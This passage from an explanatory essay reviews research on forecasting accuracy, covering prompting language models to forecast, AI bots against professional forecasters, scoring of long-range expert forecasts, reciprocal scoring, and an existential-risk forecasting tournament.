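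Schoenegger and colleagues then tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions, adding two models designed to reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the more promising ideas from the first study. None of these combinations significantly improved accuracy, even though reusing the questions on which those ideas had looked good should have favored them. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the base-rate advice produced no gain at all. A prompt written by superforecasters, which had the model invent related events and estimate odds conditional on them, worsened scores by 0.023.

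Advice to use Bayes' rule hurt the models' forecasts, even though superforecasters were much better at Bayesian problems. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do the underlying reasoning. The tasks also differ. The engine problem supplies every number, whereas a model forecasting an election has to make up the strength of each piece of evidence, and these prompts supplied no news to update on. Forecasts made with the Bayesian prompt were also bolder, averaging 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. But forecasts made with step-by-step reasoning averaged 17 points away with no loss of accuracy, so boldness doesn't fully explain the harm.

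### How far do newer models change the picture?

These models were weak forecasters by current standards. Their average Brier scores in the first study, 0.208 to 0.227, were only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that test. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project, objected that the human scores dated from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

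A live contest avoids that problem. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far short of statistical significance. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot.

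Better prompts do not seem to explain much of this progress. Metaculus gave many models the same prompt in its spring 2026 tournament, and its *FutureEval spring results* ranked the best of them 18th overall. The leading system on ForecastBench in July, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. CHAMPS KNOW also taught people to look for information and average estimates, but a system that carries out those steps is very different from a model that has only been given advice about them.

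Attempts to find better prompts automatically have had mixed results. Metaculus' *Analysis of automated prompt engineering for forecasting* describes a program that wrote and refined 100 prompts for each of three models. The best prompts helped GPT-4.1-nano a great deal, GPT-4.1 somewhat, and DeepSeek-R1 not at all. That test scored the models against human crowd forecasts instead of outcomes. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that when Metaculus later entered GPT-4.1 in a live tournament, the model scored 2.76 points per question with the optimized prompt and 4.71 with the standard one.

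The evidence that calculating base rates helps AI forecasters is still weak. Among prize-winning bots in fall 2025, those whose makers reported calculating base rates rigorously tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. In spring 2026, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* found almost no correlation (0.02) among 41 bots. Both surveys were small and relied on makers' own accounts of their methods.

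Prompts labeled "Bayesian" also did worse in both of Metaculus's prompt-writing experiments, though the samples were small. A more elaborate form of updating may still work. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches for evidence while keeping a running probability and a written summary of what it has found. On 400 past ForecastBench cases, it had the best overall score of the systems compared. Murphy calls the method "Bayesian-inspired" because the model revises its estimate without exact calculation. The model had new evidence to update on, unlike the models that Schoenegger and colleagues told to use Bayes' rule.

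## Do they carry over to long-range and technology questions?

A direct test would randomly assign some people to training, ask everyone the same questions about technology or about events a decade or more away, and wait to score the answers. The Good Judgment Project's experiments randomly assigned people to training, but no question in the first two years stayed open for more than 418 days. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts for up to 25 years ahead, but they did not assign anyone to training. They note that the research on training and superforecasters involves short-range questions, and they leave it to follow-up studies to find out how much training would help over longer periods.

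The evidence from longer horizons is therefore indirect. It concerns experts and superforecasters, and nobody assigned them to those groups at random.

### What changes with the horizon

Forecasters in the tournaments learned within months how accurate they had been. A forecast for 2050 can't be scored in time for the forecaster to learn from the result or for others to use it to decide whether to trust her. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) add in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it is hard to find short-range events that reliably indicate where long-range risks are heading.

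*How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked at past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. The forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely included probabilities. Even when a forecast was precise, the information needed to check it could be hard to find.

Base rates also become less dependable, because small errors compound. According to the training module, a long-lived autocracy has perhaps a 90% chance of surviving another year. If the risk is the same each year and independent of other years, its chance of surviving 25 years is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If the true annual figure is 95%, that chance is about 28%, roughly four times as high. For a new technology, there may be no good comparison class to start from.

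A longer period also leaves more time for surprises, which can make forecasts much less accurate even over four months. One 2011 question was about whether there would be a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea, and the stabbing of a coast guard officer settled it. Mellers and colleagues found that trained teams had an average Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

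A steady forecast of 15% would have scored 1.44, and a steady 19% 1.31. The groups were only about four percentage points apart, and we can't tell from a single question which was closer to the true probability. But people who rely on base rates will tend to give rare events low probabilities, and they will score badly when one happens. Ordinary outcomes can make up for that in a tournament with a hundred questions, but in a forecast of the next century, one rare event might matter more than everything else.

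### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had collected the long-range forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because change was uncommon but not extremely rare, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. They counted people as experts if they had worked or written extensively on the subject.

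The table shows average Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1. The "base rate" rows show what someone would have scored by giving every case a probability equal to how often the events later occurred. No one could have known those frequencies at the time.

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
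| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell over longer periods for both nuclear proliferation and border changes, but the nuclear experts kept their advantage. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to the candidates that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from non-experts. Expertise made no difference to accuracy on border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of border changes.

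The nuclear result rests on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main test of the experts' advantage also treats the three periods as separate observations, even though Pakistan's 1998 tests settled both its 10-year and 25-year questions. This makes the advantage look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, the questions favorable and the period fairly calm. Still, forecasters who spent about a minute on each country had some success 25 years out, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such forecasting is impossible.

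None of this shows that a lesson in probability would help, since the successful group had specialist knowledge. But the study did find an error that a lesson might correct. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening in the next five years should give it a 36% chance in ten years and 67% in 25. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. The formula would be easy to teach, and researchers could check within an hour whether people applied it, though not whether it made them more accurate.

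The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. The proliferation experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years and the others gave it 13%. The experts scored better because no war occurred. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against the others' 0.73, much as the trained teams did on the South China Sea question.

For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score for catastrophes. If the event happens, the forecaster's penalty is −ln(f), where f is the probability she gave it. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% would then get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.9998, but logarithmic penalties of 4.6 and 9.2. This difference matters when people disagree about whether a disaster is unlikely or almost impossible.

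### Scoring forecasts before anyone knows the answer

Mellers and Tetlock helped develop a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two separate teams and paying each person according to how closely she predicts the other team's median forecast. If she expects the other team to look hard for the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

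The obvious danger is that people will agree on an answer that takes less work. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters win a prize only if they give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, or they could skip it and all say zero. In either case, no one would gain by changing her answer alone. The authors argue that if everyone knows at least one member will do the research, and expects careful researchers to reach the same number, the others must do it too.

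Their more general model describes a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best report is a weighted average:

f = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

If she thinks the others will be right on average, the two estimates are equal and she reports what she believes. If she thinks they will be too low by b, she lowers her own report by πb/(α + π), so a bigger prize moves her report further from her real view. Karger and colleagues respond that she has little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. But those records come mostly from short-range questions, so they are least reassuring for distant questions, where the method is needed most.

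The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than a month ahead. They randomly assigned people to three groups and told them that prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or on a random draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the random draw group. The accuracy group did slightly but significantly better on a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates.

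This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring over a few weeks. It is weaker evidence for long-range use, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what actually happened, which tied the participants' target to real outcomes. On a question about 2100, each team's only target would be the other team's forecast.

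A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be inaccurate. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast for deaths that year without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost three times that many people had died by the end of September. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterward, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

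### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Tetlock, but not Mellers, co-wrote the published study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

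The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when they had little prospect of being proved wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That fits their explanation, but people who sincerely think that only much more powerful AI will be dangerous would likely make the same forecasts.

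By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still did not beat extending the trend.

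Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

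The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Together, the four results would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they all resulted from rapid progress in language models, so the evidence is much weaker.

On the climate questions, however, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be removing from the air, and experts overestimated it by more. People who work on a technology may simply expect it to advance quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen and carbon removal.

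Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks, so the Forecasting Research Institute cannot use these scores to decide who is right about extinction. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of training, because superforecasters were selected for accuracy.

### Should people rely on superforecasters for AI timelines?

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reviewed the Good Judgment Project's methods well before these results, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Mellers's own view of what human forecasters do well appears in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023). The paper is about politics, but AI timelines raise a similar problem.

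Statistical models usually match or beat human judgment when they can learn from many similar cases, as in medicine. A model of psychiatric patients can draw on thousands of them, while an analyst forecasting the effects of Syria's civil war has only other civil wars, which are fewer and less alike. Mellers and colleagues think people are useful for choosing the questions, the relevant variables and the comparison class, and for noticing when conditions have changed. Algorithms are better at combining the evidence consistently. They favor using both, and cite a system that predicted clinical trial results better with human estimates than without them. They wrote this before language models began to rival superforecasters on short-range questions, so the division of labor may already need revising.

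The same paper describes an analysis of why training, teamwork and elite teams improved accuracy in the tournaments. More than half of the gain came from reducing noise, or random scatter in people's judgments, although the researchers had expected to find mainly a reduction in bias. This is some reason to think training could help at longer range, since less erratic judgment should be useful for any question. But reducing noise would do little for forecasters who share a mistaken assumption, such as that AI will keep improving at its old pace.

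Superforecasters do have some advantages on AI. They have a record of accuracy, and most have no career invested in AI turning out to be important. Whether AI causes a catastrophe will also depend partly on how governments respond, which is closer to the questions they proved themselves on. But the nuclear experts did not show the tendency to exaggerate that one might suspect in people who study a danger. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

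Forecasts of AI timelines depend heavily on how fast the technology will improve, and superforecasters did worst at predicting this. Their 2022 estimates were far too low, which makes them a poor guide to AI progress now. The experts' estimates were better but also far too low. Both groups' forecasts for 2030 cannot be scored yet. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

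Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect the most useful forecasters to be those who revise short-range forecasts quickly enough for policymakers to adjust, rather than those who try to see decades ahead. Experts would name early signs of a distant risk, and forecasters would estimate the chance of each one. Training already seems to help with short-range forecasts, but the approach depends on experts choosing signs that do precede the danger. Karger and his coauthors also recommend practicing skills that the original lessons did not emphasize, such as estimating probabilities below 1% and recognizing when a stable system could slip out of control.
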